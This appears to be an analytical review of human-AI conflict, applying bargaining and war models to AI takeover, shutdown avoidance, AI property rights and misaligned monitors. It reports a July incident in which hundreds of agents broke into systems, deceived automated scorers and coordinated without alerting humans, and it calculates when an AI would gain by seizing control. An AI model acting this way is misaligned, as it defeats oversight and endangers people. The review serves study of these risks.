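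The case supports instrumental convergence's prediction of resource-seeking better than its prediction of self-preservation. Many agents sought resources that their assignment gave them no right to use. But some deliberately risked or ended their own runs, giving up on their own tasks to gain information for the other agents, which an agent with a strong drive to survive would be unlikely to do.

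The attack also weakens one of Thorstad's reasons for confidence, because it shows that language models' moral understanding protects people less than he suggests. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged this but wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part. A few agents held back from particular acts. When one asked the others whether to email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried to. So these systems understood what people wanted and mostly did something else. Still, the attack came nowhere near permanently disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's conclusion could still be right.

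How far the result extends to other systems is uncertain. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, which the investigators could not test. Greenblatt's (2026) summary attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered. According to the company, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. The July activity was therefore part of a longer episode, most of which METR did not examine.

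### Whether many systems would act together

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI need not be superintelligent to overpower humanity. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The essay estimates that a company that had just trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The essay explicitly assumes that the copies would be hostile and would cooperate, and argues only about what they could do in that case.

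Goldstein suggests that AI workers might first cooperate by striking, then pool money, and later set up forces to protect one another, eventually funded by taxes. They might also fight without a government of their own, as guerrillas do in civil wars.

The July agents organised themselves much faster than that. Within days they had conventions for assigning work and vetoing one another's plans. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. METR noticed none of the free-riding that often ruins collective efforts among people. The agents also made mistakes. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it got no reply.

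These agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate, since most were probably copies of one model and all faced the same scorer. Systems from rival companies would have less in common. Even two copies of the same model could be opponents if one bought electricity for a steelworks and the other for a data centre competing for the same supply. The July case shows that hundreds of agents can organise without a human leader, but not whether AI systems with different assignments would side with one another against people.

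### Overreach or lasting aims

An agent overreaches when it breaks rules to finish a task someone gave it. An agent with lasting aims against people would keep pursuing those aims after the task ended and in other tasks. Either agent might steal the same password, so we cannot tell from the theft alone which kind of agent did it.

| What to look for | Overreach | Lasting aims against people | The July agents |
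|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of making the task solvable | Rule-breaking mostly stops | Rule-breaking continues when useful | Those that began looking for cheats usually had impossible tasks |
| Targets of deception | Scorers and security checks that block the task | People who might discover the aim | Mostly automated checks, rarely people |
| Use of stolen access | Finishing the task | Keeping power for later purposes | Mainly learning about the scorer |
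| Behavior in unrelated work | No common hidden aim | The same aim keeps returning | Outside METR's inquiry |

Overreach is the better explanation of this evidence, although the agents that sacrificed their own scores to help others were pursuing a goal wider than their individual assignments. That goal still seems to have been mostly to pass tests, and METR found no sign that it included a plan against humanity.

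Good behavior under observation would not show that a system lacks hostile aims, because a system with such aims would have a strong reason to hide them. The agents' written reasoning is more informative in this case, since they seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. Answering these questions could take weeks or months.

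In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggests in reply that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. Both could be right, since instrumental convergence doesn't require malice and the break-in happened either way.

Whether a system has a lasting aim of its own also matters less as its assignments grow longer. Suppose an owner tells a system to expand a data centre for ten years, and it overreaches by diverting the city's electricity. The residents lose their electricity just as they would if the system had a lasting aim of its own. But the owner could end the conflict by changing the assignment, if the system still accepts new instructions. Otherwise, the residents would have to overpower it or reach an agreement with it.

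## Why opposed goals might lead to war instead of a bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever go to war when fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. His bargaining model treats war as a failed negotiation. Goldstein applies the model to people and AI systems.

### The deals that both sides prefer to war

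Suppose sides A and B both want a region's electricity, and call the total supply 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p. The war destroys a fraction d of the supply, and the winner takes the rest. A's expected share from war is therefore p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). These are their disagreement points, meaning what each side can expect if bargaining fails.

A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d). B will accept any division that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share can be at most 1 minus that amount. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war whenever

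p(1 − d) ≤ A's share ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Subtracting the lower end from the upper end leaves d, so the range of possible deals is exactly as wide as the fraction that war would destroy. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, and any share for A from 0.4 to 0.6 beats fighting. (Goldstein's prose gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects from war, not A's share.)

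If A is much stronger, with p = 0.9, the range moves to 0.72–0.92 but is just as wide. A stronger side can demand more, and the weaker side does better by conceding it than by fighting. So even if AI systems want the same resources as people and would probably win a war, it doesn't follow that they will attack.

The model applies only when the two sides can divide the resource. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal research, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) mention disputes over sacred sites, where each side accepts only complete victory. A deal would also be impossible with an AI whose goal ruled out any human control of electricity. But most resources an AI might want, such as chips, land and energy, are divisible.

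### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range disappears if the two sides are too optimistic about winning. Suppose each puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, and war would again destroy a fifth of the supply. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, so together they want at least 1.12, but there is only 1 to share. If each put its chance at 0.6, they would want 0.96 between them and could still agree. The sides can also be more optimistic and still agree if war is more destructive. If it would destroy two fifths of the supply (d = 0.4), two sides that both put their chances at 0.7 would expect only 0.42 each.

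Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would find it unusually hard to judge who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war before, and nobody can work out the chance of victory from benchmark scores. Germs and nerve gas, which can kill people, do not harm software. People also cannot read a system's plans from its internal workings, and systems often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

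But two sides can be uncertain without disagreeing. If they knew equally little, both might put the odds at 50% and split the electricity evenly. Goldstein recognizes this and gives further reasons why their estimates might differ. People and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and both have reasons to bluff. Many people may also keep thinking of AI as a tool that could never resist them, and so put their own chance of winning at 1. In the example above, they would then demand at least 0.8, and no deal would be possible once the AI put its own chance of winning above 0.25.

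Talking honestly would help, but the side with private knowledge of its strength has a reason to exaggerate. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this can make some risk of war unavoidable, whatever the negotiating procedure. To put numbers on their result:

1. An AI system is either strong, with an 80% chance of beating people, or weak, with a 20% chance. It knows which, and people think the two equally likely. War would cost each side 0.1.
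2. A strong system expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war and will accept nothing less.
3. If people gave 0.7 to every system that claimed to be strong, weak systems would make the same claim. People would always be left with 0.3, but by fighting they would expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
4. People must therefore refuse such claims often enough to make lying risky for a weak system, and they will sometimes end up fighting a strong one.

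With these numbers, the chance of war is at least 25%. It would be zero if the only unknown were how much the system minded fighting, because both sides would then accept a split in proportion to their known strength. Knowing an AI's capabilities therefore helps more to keep the peace than knowing its preferences. Inspections could reveal some of those capabilities, but a system that proved it could break into the power grid would also show engineers which weaknesses to repair.

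### When the balance of power is about to change

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning may still fight if those odds are about to change. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one cannot trust the other to keep it later.

Suppose the electricity supply is worth 1 now and 1 later. People would beat the AI with probability q1 now and q2 later. A war now settles who controls the supply in both periods and destroys the fraction d of each, so people expect 2·q1(1 − d) from it. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can offer them now is the whole present supply, which is 1. Once it is stronger, it need only give them what they could get by fighting at that point, q2(1 − d). People prefer war now if

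2·q1(1 − d) > 1 + q2(1 − d)

If d = 0.2 and q2 = 0.2, keeping the peace is worth 1.16. If q1 = 0.9, war now is worth 1.44, so people attack. If q1 = 0.7, war now is worth 1.12, so they keep the peace. An attack by a side that expects to be weaker later is a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

The AI would lose badly from such a war, so it would like to promise people a better deal later. If it kept only what it could get by fighting in the second period, 0.64, people would have 0.36 later and 1.36 in total. They would still attack when q1 = 0.9. When q1 = 0.8, war now is worth 1.28, so they would hold off if they believed the promise. They have little reason to believe it, since nobody could force the AI to keep it. An AI that foresees the attack may also strike first.

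The risk of war depends heavily on how fast the AI gains power. Suppose the electricity supply is worth 1 every year, each year counts for 5% less than the one before, and the AI's chance of winning is due to rise from 10% to 80%. If the rise takes a single year, a theorem in Baliga and Sjöström's survey implies that people will attack unless their losses from war would exceed about 13 years' supply. If the rise is spread steadily over 40 years, the same reasoning puts the threshold at only about 1.4 years' supply. Both figures leave out the AI's own losses. People would very likely lose more than 1.4 years' supply in a war, so in this example a slow transition is fairly safe, while a sudden one could lead to war.

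Goldstein expects sudden shifts, partly because AI systems may improve themselves and partly because training with more data and computing power has sometimes produced new abilities abruptly. But a jump in benchmark scores need not bring a jump in the chance of winning a war, which also depends on factories, weapons and access to other computers. A preventive attack also requires people to notice the shift coming and act together while they are still ahead.

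### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Sometimes the deal itself would change the balance of power. In Goldstein's examples, an AI system becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it agrees to an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would make the system somewhat stronger.

Baliga and Sjöström call a version of this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to pay off Danish invaders. The same problem can arise with computing power. Suppose an AI that holds a share x of the world's chips would beat people with probability 0.5 + 0.4x, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the chips by fighting. With a tenth of the chips, the AI expects 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44 from war, so people have to give it more chips to keep the peace. But every extra chip also improves its chances in a war,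 and it would prefer peace only once it held two thirds of them. That would leave people with 0.33, and they expect 0.36 from fighting at once, so they fight. If the AI had started with a fifth of the chips, people would have expected only 0.32 from war and made the concession.

Baliga and Sjöström report Fearon's later finding that two sides can still avoid war through a series of small, short-term deals if power rises smoothly with resources and each deal holds for a while. For instance, people might review an AI's computing budget every month. This finding weakens Goldstein's claim that self-improvement leaves no room for compromise, but such deals would not help if one small increase in computing suddenly gave the AI a decisive ability.

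### Whether a war would stay limited

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, has more to do with how far a war would spread than with why it would start. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If one side fights a limited war and the other a total one, the first gets nothing and the second gets 0.3. Each side therefore expects to do better by fighting a limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

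People at war have often solved this problem without negotiating, by settling on a focal point, an option so conspicuous that each side expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave coastlines and the non-use of nuclear weapons as examples. Goldstein argues that such limits depend on symmetry. Armies spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own from retaliation. AI systems may have no civilians or cities to threaten, their data centres may stand inside human cities, and a ban on germ warfare would protect only people.

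The expectation of total war could make war less likely to start. If the fraction destroyed rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the range of acceptable deals becomes three times as wide. The lack of focal points could therefore make war between people and AI less frequent but more destructive.

If striking first gives a large advantage, fear alone can start a war, as Baliga and Sjöström describe. A few opponents would attack no matter what. Those who prefer peace but would lose little by attacking then strike before they are hit, which frightens others who are slightly more reluctant. Under certain conditions the fear spreads until everyone attacks, even if real aggressors are very rare. Strategists call this preemptive war, because the attacker fears an immediate strike rather than a gradual loss of power. Friendly messages can sometimes stop it, but they would help less against systems that make decisions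 in a fraction of a second, because people would have no time to respond.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein offers a remedy for each of his three causes. He suggests reducing disagreement through better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He would prevent sudden power shifts by limiting the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. He would supply focal points by making the two sides more alike, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed publishing "price lists" for acts of war. Such a list might match each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city.

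The limit on growth has the best support from the model. It slows the power shift and gives people time to measure what the systems can do. It is also the hardest to keep while states compete for the lead.

Some of the other proposals work against each other. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs so that they would struggle to act together, but he also considers giving them a democratic state. If their divisions kept them from fighting a war together, those divisions would also keep them from upholding a treaty, because none of them could make the others obey it. A territory full of data centres would also strengthen the AI side, which might lead people into Ethelred's trap. His case for an AI democracy relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another, but that finding comes from countries whose voters die in wars and pay for them, and AI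 voters might do neither.

### Trade as a reason not to attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and the same philosopher, argue that today's law pushes people and AI systems towards war. An AI cannot own property or enforce a contract, so people can make it no promise that a court would uphold. Each side chooses either to attack, meaning to try to destroy or permanently disempower the other, or to leave it alone. The payoffs below are illustrative, with people's first:

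| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side gets 5,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent and 3,000 if both stay peaceful. Against an opponent that attacks, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful.

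The result depends heavily on the figure of 5,000, which holds only if an attack on a peaceful opponent succeeds. If the attack succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 1,000, it is worth 3,000 on average, the same as peace. With any lower chance of success, peace is worth more. The game also gives each side one irreversible choice and no chance to negotiate, while Fearon's model lets them look for a deal first.

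Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which companies already have under private law. People and AI systems could then make many small trades. Neither side would risk much on any one trade, and an attack would end all future trades.

If, for illustration, trade brings each side 300 a year, and each year counts for 90% of the one before, the total is worth 3,000. This raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000, while attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5,000. If trade brought only 100 a year, peace would be worth 4,000 and both sides would still attack. Even with the larger gains, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. The larger gains therefore replace the prisoner's dilemma with a problem of trust, in which each side keeps the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

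An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* predicts that giving AI systems only a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Such a right creates no future gains that an attack would destroy. But economic rights have weaknesses too. A parliament that grants them can repeal them, and an AI that grows rich through trade also grows stronger. The arrangement may also fail once people have nothing to sell that the AI wants.

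Humanity consists of many actors, and the game changes when a particular company or government takes its place as a player. An AI that can run only on its maker's servers would lose its own electricity and repairs if it attacked the company, so a successful attack might be worth 2,000 to it instead of 5,000. The company would also lose from deleting its best product while its competitors kept theirs. If both prizes fall below the 3,000 that peace is worth, each side attacks only out of fear. If the AI later finds other places to run, its prize rises again, and a company that foresees this may delete it early, which is a form of preventive attack. Governments would face similar choices with AI systems that ran their power grids or defences.

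Promises to an AI are also less reliable when there are several human actors. A company may honour its contract with an AI, but a government might still seize the servers. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, adds that rival human groups might offer an AI rewards for its loyalty. An AI that had no reason to fight humanity as a whole could then gain by fighting one group on behalf of another.

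### When an AI would gain by seizing control

Saklakov's January 2026 paper is mainly about a single AI and a single human authority. The AI gets a reward of 1 in every time step while it runs, and in each step there is a chance s that people switch it off permanently. It can instead seize control immediately, take a one-off penalty C, and run forever. As in Turner's power-seeking theorem, the discount rate γ measures how much weight the AI gives later rewards.

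- If it stays under human control, it expects 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).
- If it seizes control, it expects γ/(1 − γ) − C.

Seizing control pays if C is below the threshold

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

With γ = 0.99 and s = 1%, the threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to eliminate the risk. The first, fourth and fifth rows below are Saklakov's cases, and the other two apply his formula to smaller risks.

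| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost the AI would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | none: it never seizes control |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | none: it never seizes control |

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if an AI would lose nothing by seizing control, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first, and the AI will expect them to. He proposes building AI systems that would lose by fighting, either because of their values or because of outside controls, but says it may be computationally infeasible to check whether a complex system meets this condition.

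The second and third rows suggest a remedy that his model omits because it has no bargaining. The AI's motive comes from the risk of shutdown, so people could remove the motive by making shutdown rare enough. An AI might accept a deal under which people switch it off only for specified offences. This would again raise a commitment problem, since each side would have to believe that the other would keep to the terms.

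The assumption that a takeover always succeeds matters even more. If failure means permanent shutdown, an AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per time step would need a better than 51% chance of success before it tried, even if the attempt had no other downside. The length of a time step also matters, because a 1% risk per day means people will almost certainly switch the system off within a year, while at 1% per year it would run for about a century on average.

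Saklakov also relies on Turner's theorem to claim that almost every possible goal would lead a misaligned AI to resist shutdown. That overstates the theorem, since being off was best in a third of cases in the earlier two-room example. An AI could also avoid shutdown by being useful.

### AI that is far stronger than people

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He writes that strategic models don't apply to much stronger systems, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. Both sides have a reason to bargain because they want to avoid the losses of fighting, but the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows.

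Fearon's formula still gives a range of possible deals when an AI is almost certain to win a war, but all of them leave people with very little. If the AI would win with probability 0.999 and war would destroy only a thousandth of the electricity in dispute, it would demand at least 99.8% of the supply. People could get at most 0.2%, and only if the AI let them have the entire gain from avoiding war. With rapid progress, AI systems could go from too weak to fight to too strong to need a deal within a few years. People would then have little time to negotiate while they could still do serious damage in a war.

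## What people would get from a peaceful bargain with a much stronger AI

Suppose a city used 100 units of electricity before AI arrived. The system that runs the nearby data centres can now outbid the residents for power, and if talks fail they will have 30 units left. Any deal that gives them more than 30 is an improvement on that, so they might accept 40. Both sides prefer this deal to a fight, but it leaves the residents with 60 units less than they had before AI arrived.

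Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal (its disagreement point), and a much stronger party can reduce what the other side would get. Fearon's model compares peace with war, so it does not settle whether people would do well under a peaceful bargain. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, instead compares the peaceful bargain with life before AI.

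### When exchange is enough

In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x, and the AI uses the rest to pursue its own goal. Three quantities decide whether trade alone can keep people as well off as before:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people's help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it needs nobody.
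- x̄ is the smallest share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure working. If people get less, the AI loses their help.
- x_h is the share that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

The last of these can be small, because AI also makes the resources people hold more productive. Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of those resources. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so sx was 1. They are equally well off when sx is 1 again, so x_h = 1/s. If s = 10, they need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

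Now suppose the AI does not care about people at all. Working alone with all the resources, it produces a fraction θ of its full potential. If it pays people a share x and gets their help, it produces 1 − x. It gains from the deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never pay more than 1 − θ. People need more than x_h to come out ahead, and they need at least x̄ to be of any use. A share that suits both sides therefore exists only if

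θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With s = 10 and x̄ = 0.05, exchange can be enough until θ reaches 0.9. An AI with θ = 0.8 would give people up to 20% of the resources, twice what they need. At θ = 0.95 it would give at most 5%, which would leave people with about 62% of their earlier welfare.

The condition does not include the AI's capability. If a system becomes a thousand times as productive, both its gain from human help and what it could produce alone grow a thousandfold. People's position depends instead on how much of the work behind AI, such as mining, chipmaking and repairing power lines, still requires them. Mohseni assumes, but does not claim to prove, that an AI's independence rises with its capability. If the economy keeps producing new tasks that only people can do, θ might never reach 0.9.

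Even below that threshold, the AI may give people less than it could. If it has enough bargaining power, it gives them only enough to keep them working, or what they would have without a deal if that is more. In the example, people who would lose half their welfare if talks failed could end up with the same 62%, even if the AI could do nothing without them. Mohseni also considers a case where s = 3 and the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. Exchange remains possible until θ passes two thirds, but people fall below their old standard when θ is about a third.

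Bargaining power here includes patience, speed and the ability to make binding commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how AI systems bargaining with one another might commit in advance never to accept less than a certain share of a resource. The same ability would give an AI a large advantage over people, who find it hard to bind themselves so firmly.

### Leverage over an AI that needs nobody

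Once θ = 1, people have nothing to sell that the AI cannot make for itself, and their only remaining leverage is the ability to reduce its output. Mohseni measures this with γ, the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed (unrelated to the discount rate in the power-seeking theorem). With s = 10, people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output (γ > 0.1). This leverage adds to any they have from trade, so at θ = 0.95 they would need to be able to destroy only a little over a twentieth.

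Because γ is a fraction, it shrinks as the AI grows. If people can disable ten power stations, they threaten a fifth of the output of a system that runs on fifty, but only a fiftieth once it runs on five hundred. Such an arrangement is also deterrence rather than partnership, because the AI would be better off without people. It therefore has a lasting reason to find and remove whatever they could use against it.

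Competition among several AIs for human help can raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ, because that is all the help is worth. People also compete with one another. If several countries can each supply the same mineral, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement point. Lasting leverage comes from controlling something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a group with 5% of the population controls the chips and stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even though the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else becomes worse off than before AI at a much lower θ, mostly because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

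### How much the AI would have to care

An AI that needs nobody might still give people resources because it cares about them. Mohseni represents this by a weight α (alpha), so that the AI maximizes (1 − α) times its own goal output plus α times human welfare. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, people come out ahead only if

α > κ/(κ + s/e)

Here κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, its output per unit of resources, and e is about 2.718. With s = 10, the required weight is 0.73 at κ = 10, 0.96 at κ = 100 and 0.996 at κ = 1,000. The weight rises because a more capable AI gives up more output for each unit of resources it leaves to people. The exact figures depend on the arbitrary units used for the two payoffs, but the weight rises towards 1 whatever the units.

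That rise depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to that unit's value to people at x_h. Instrumental convergence supports only part of this premise. Even if almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, the benefit need not keep growing with capability. For example, an AI whose goal was to run a city's trains on time would soon have all the resources it could use.

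The premise also fails if AI improves human productivity as fast as its own. If s always equals κ, the required weight stays at 0.73 however capable the AI becomes. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In the combinations where people were weakest, the median required weight was 0.984 if the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.511 if it did not. An AI that doesn't need people must care about them in both cases, but it must be almost perfectly aligned only if its goal grows with its capability.

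### Whether caring systems would survive competition

AI systems come in many versions, and some may spread faster than others. Mohseni assumes that each version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned version that leaves people 10% of its resources keeps 90%, while a misaligned one keeps everything unless someone catches it.

If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take half of what those systems hold, misaligned systems lose 25% on average and die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the average loss is 7.5%, and misaligned systems gradually replace the aligned ones. Aligned systems last only if the expected penalty for misalignment is larger than the share they leave to people, so more generous systems need stricter enforcement to survive.

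The monitors may be AI systems from the same population, and misaligned monitors may not report anyone. In the example with the 25% penalty, misaligned systems would still die out if they started as less than 60% of the population, but would take over if they started above 60%. If detection were half as good, that threshold would be 20%.

This result depends on its assumption about growth. Today, AI companies decide which AI systems to copy, and they choose ones that customers like and that cause little trouble. Mohseni's model allows for this kind of selection by counting a developer's decision to retire a system as a penalty. The danger grows if AI systems come to own resources and pay for their own copies. Giving them property rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would bring the world closer to Mohseni's model in this respect.

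### Why a selfish AI might hold back

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much more optimistic, even though he assumes the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and far stronger than people. In his example, an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If people can punish theft and would find it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys what it needs. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

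In the first case, people cannot punish the AI but can move part of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The local AI can steal everything now and collect little afterwards, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Let stealing bring S in the first year and s in every later year, while skimming brings T every year. If β is the weight the AI gives next year compared with this one, it skims when

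β ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, the AI holds back if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

In the second case, people have nowhere to go, but they have less reason to produce anything next year if they lose everything. The same formula therefore applies, with taxation in place of skimming. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has a stake in his subjects' output. Thompson expects a digital system with backups to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He suggests it might even bind itself to a fixed tax to encourage people to produce more. He warns against a proposal to prevent power-seeking by building AI systems that care only about the near future, because an impatient AI would rather plunder than tax.

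The last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and it can seize what people have if they fail to deliver. The AI pays when β is at least I/E, where E is the value of buying the zinc and I is what the AI could gain by ignoring people and working on something else. If E = 50 and I = 40, β must be at least 0.8. This case comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

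Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI does not care about the future.

### What happens when human output is worth little

A fall in the value of human output would not by itself undermine taxation, because the required patience stays the same if S, T and s all shrink to a thousandth of their size. But the AI may find better uses for the land people occupy and the energy they use.

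Suppose the AI can evict people and run the land itself, earning 40 a year afterwards instead of 20. It then does better by taxing people only if β is at least 0.67. If it can earn 55, the threshold is 0.89. If it can earn 60 or more, it does better by evicting them however patient it is. Above 60, a more patient AI gains more from eviction because it values the later years more highly. Thompson rules this out by assuming that taxation always brings in more than the AI would get in the years after a theft.

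His reason is comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but it would rather use its computing power to design nanomachines, so it leaves the zinc to them. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something to production, and that to be worth keeping, they have to add more than the value of what they use.

Fleeing protects people even less in this situation. A rival AI has little reason to admit refugees who consume more than they produce, and an AI that wants the land may prefer that they leave. Thompson mentions that a rival might take less because it is kinder or has little use for zinc. People would then be safe there, but more because of that AI's goals than because of competition.

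Trade on credit ends once the AI gains more from other activities than from buying zinc, because I is then larger than E and no β below 1 is high enough to sustain it. In the model the AI then ignores people, who go on living at subsistence level. That could be tolerable if they kept their land. The model assumes that robbing such poor people is not worth the effort, but this is more plausible if the AI would gain only a few sacks of zinc than if it would gain the land under a city.

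Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which he thinks would have little reason to steal but might cause serious pollution. He thinks people could perhaps pay it to stop polluting. But they could pay it only if they had something it wanted, and then it would also have a reason to steal.

### Law as a substitute for leverage

In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson did not expect people to have much to offer in the long run. He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need their neighbors to respect property, but not to share their values or want their labor. He argued that people could have a long and prosperous future if robots kept the peace with them under the same law robots use among themselves. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his prediction that people's "retirement income" would then buy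 "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why powerful AI systems might keep to such a law. If a coalition of them robbed people, each member would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next, and others would stop working and investing. He points out that the other 49 US states could change the law and take Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, but they don't. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he contrasts his proposal, under which people can live entirely off what they own, with that of Salib and Goldstein, which assumes that AI systems still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres.

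Mohseni objects that someone has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If another AI does, people depend on whether it cares about them, and if a constraint inside the AI does, that constraint is a form of alignment. Mohseni leaves out Assadi's case, in which AI systems would enforce the law to protect themselves. In Mohseni's terms, their fear of lawlessness is a source of γ. People who live on a tenth of the resources are safe if the AI systems would lose more than a tenth of their output by robbing them. Unlike people's ability to disable power stations, this loss grows with the economy, because a panic among investors does more damage when there is more to invest. If s rises to 100, people need only a hundredth of the resources, so a much smaller panic would deter theft.

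The argument requires AI systems to treat theft from people as a threat to themselves. The Alaskan comparison is weak support for this. Alaskans are citizens with votes and relatives in other states, and any rule that allowed Congress to rob them could also be used against Ohio. The distinction between people and machines is much sharper. AI systems could agree to take property only from humans, and each system would know that it was exempt. Law also protects only what people already own, so it would do little for someone who lives on wages.

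*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. Trade with the whole world economy is worth a lot, but an economy run above all to please you would be worth far more. So even if a shared law kept people safe, they would lose a great deal by giving up on AI that shares their values.

### Whether an AI that needs nothing would leave people alone

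Barnett (2024) supports legal rights for AI systems in *Consider granting AIs freedom* and gives a further reason for optimism in the comments below the post. As people become less important to the economy, harming them gets easier, but there is also less to gain from it. Hunter-gatherers hardly ever obstruct anyone's plans today, so almost nobody has a reason to fight them. If they ran the major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to fight them.

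People often kill wild animals they have no quarrel with, simply by clearing forests. Barnett gives three reasons to expect AIs to treat humans better than this. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. They might also enhance their abilities or upload their minds to computers. And AIs may develop norms against harming weaker agents, because each AI could one day be weaker than its successors. Barnett thinks people could at least secure a comfortable retirement, though he admits he has not fully defended this view.

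Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes it in the same discussion. He asks readers to imagine an AI that would double its expected wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, even allowing for a 40% chance of being caught. Both sides would prefer a bargain in which people pay the AI not to release it, but this is extortion, and another AI could make the same threat five minutes later. The deal gets worse for people as they lose the ability to fight back and have less to offer. In the end, Byrnes argues, the AI systems would offer people a painless death if they do not resist.

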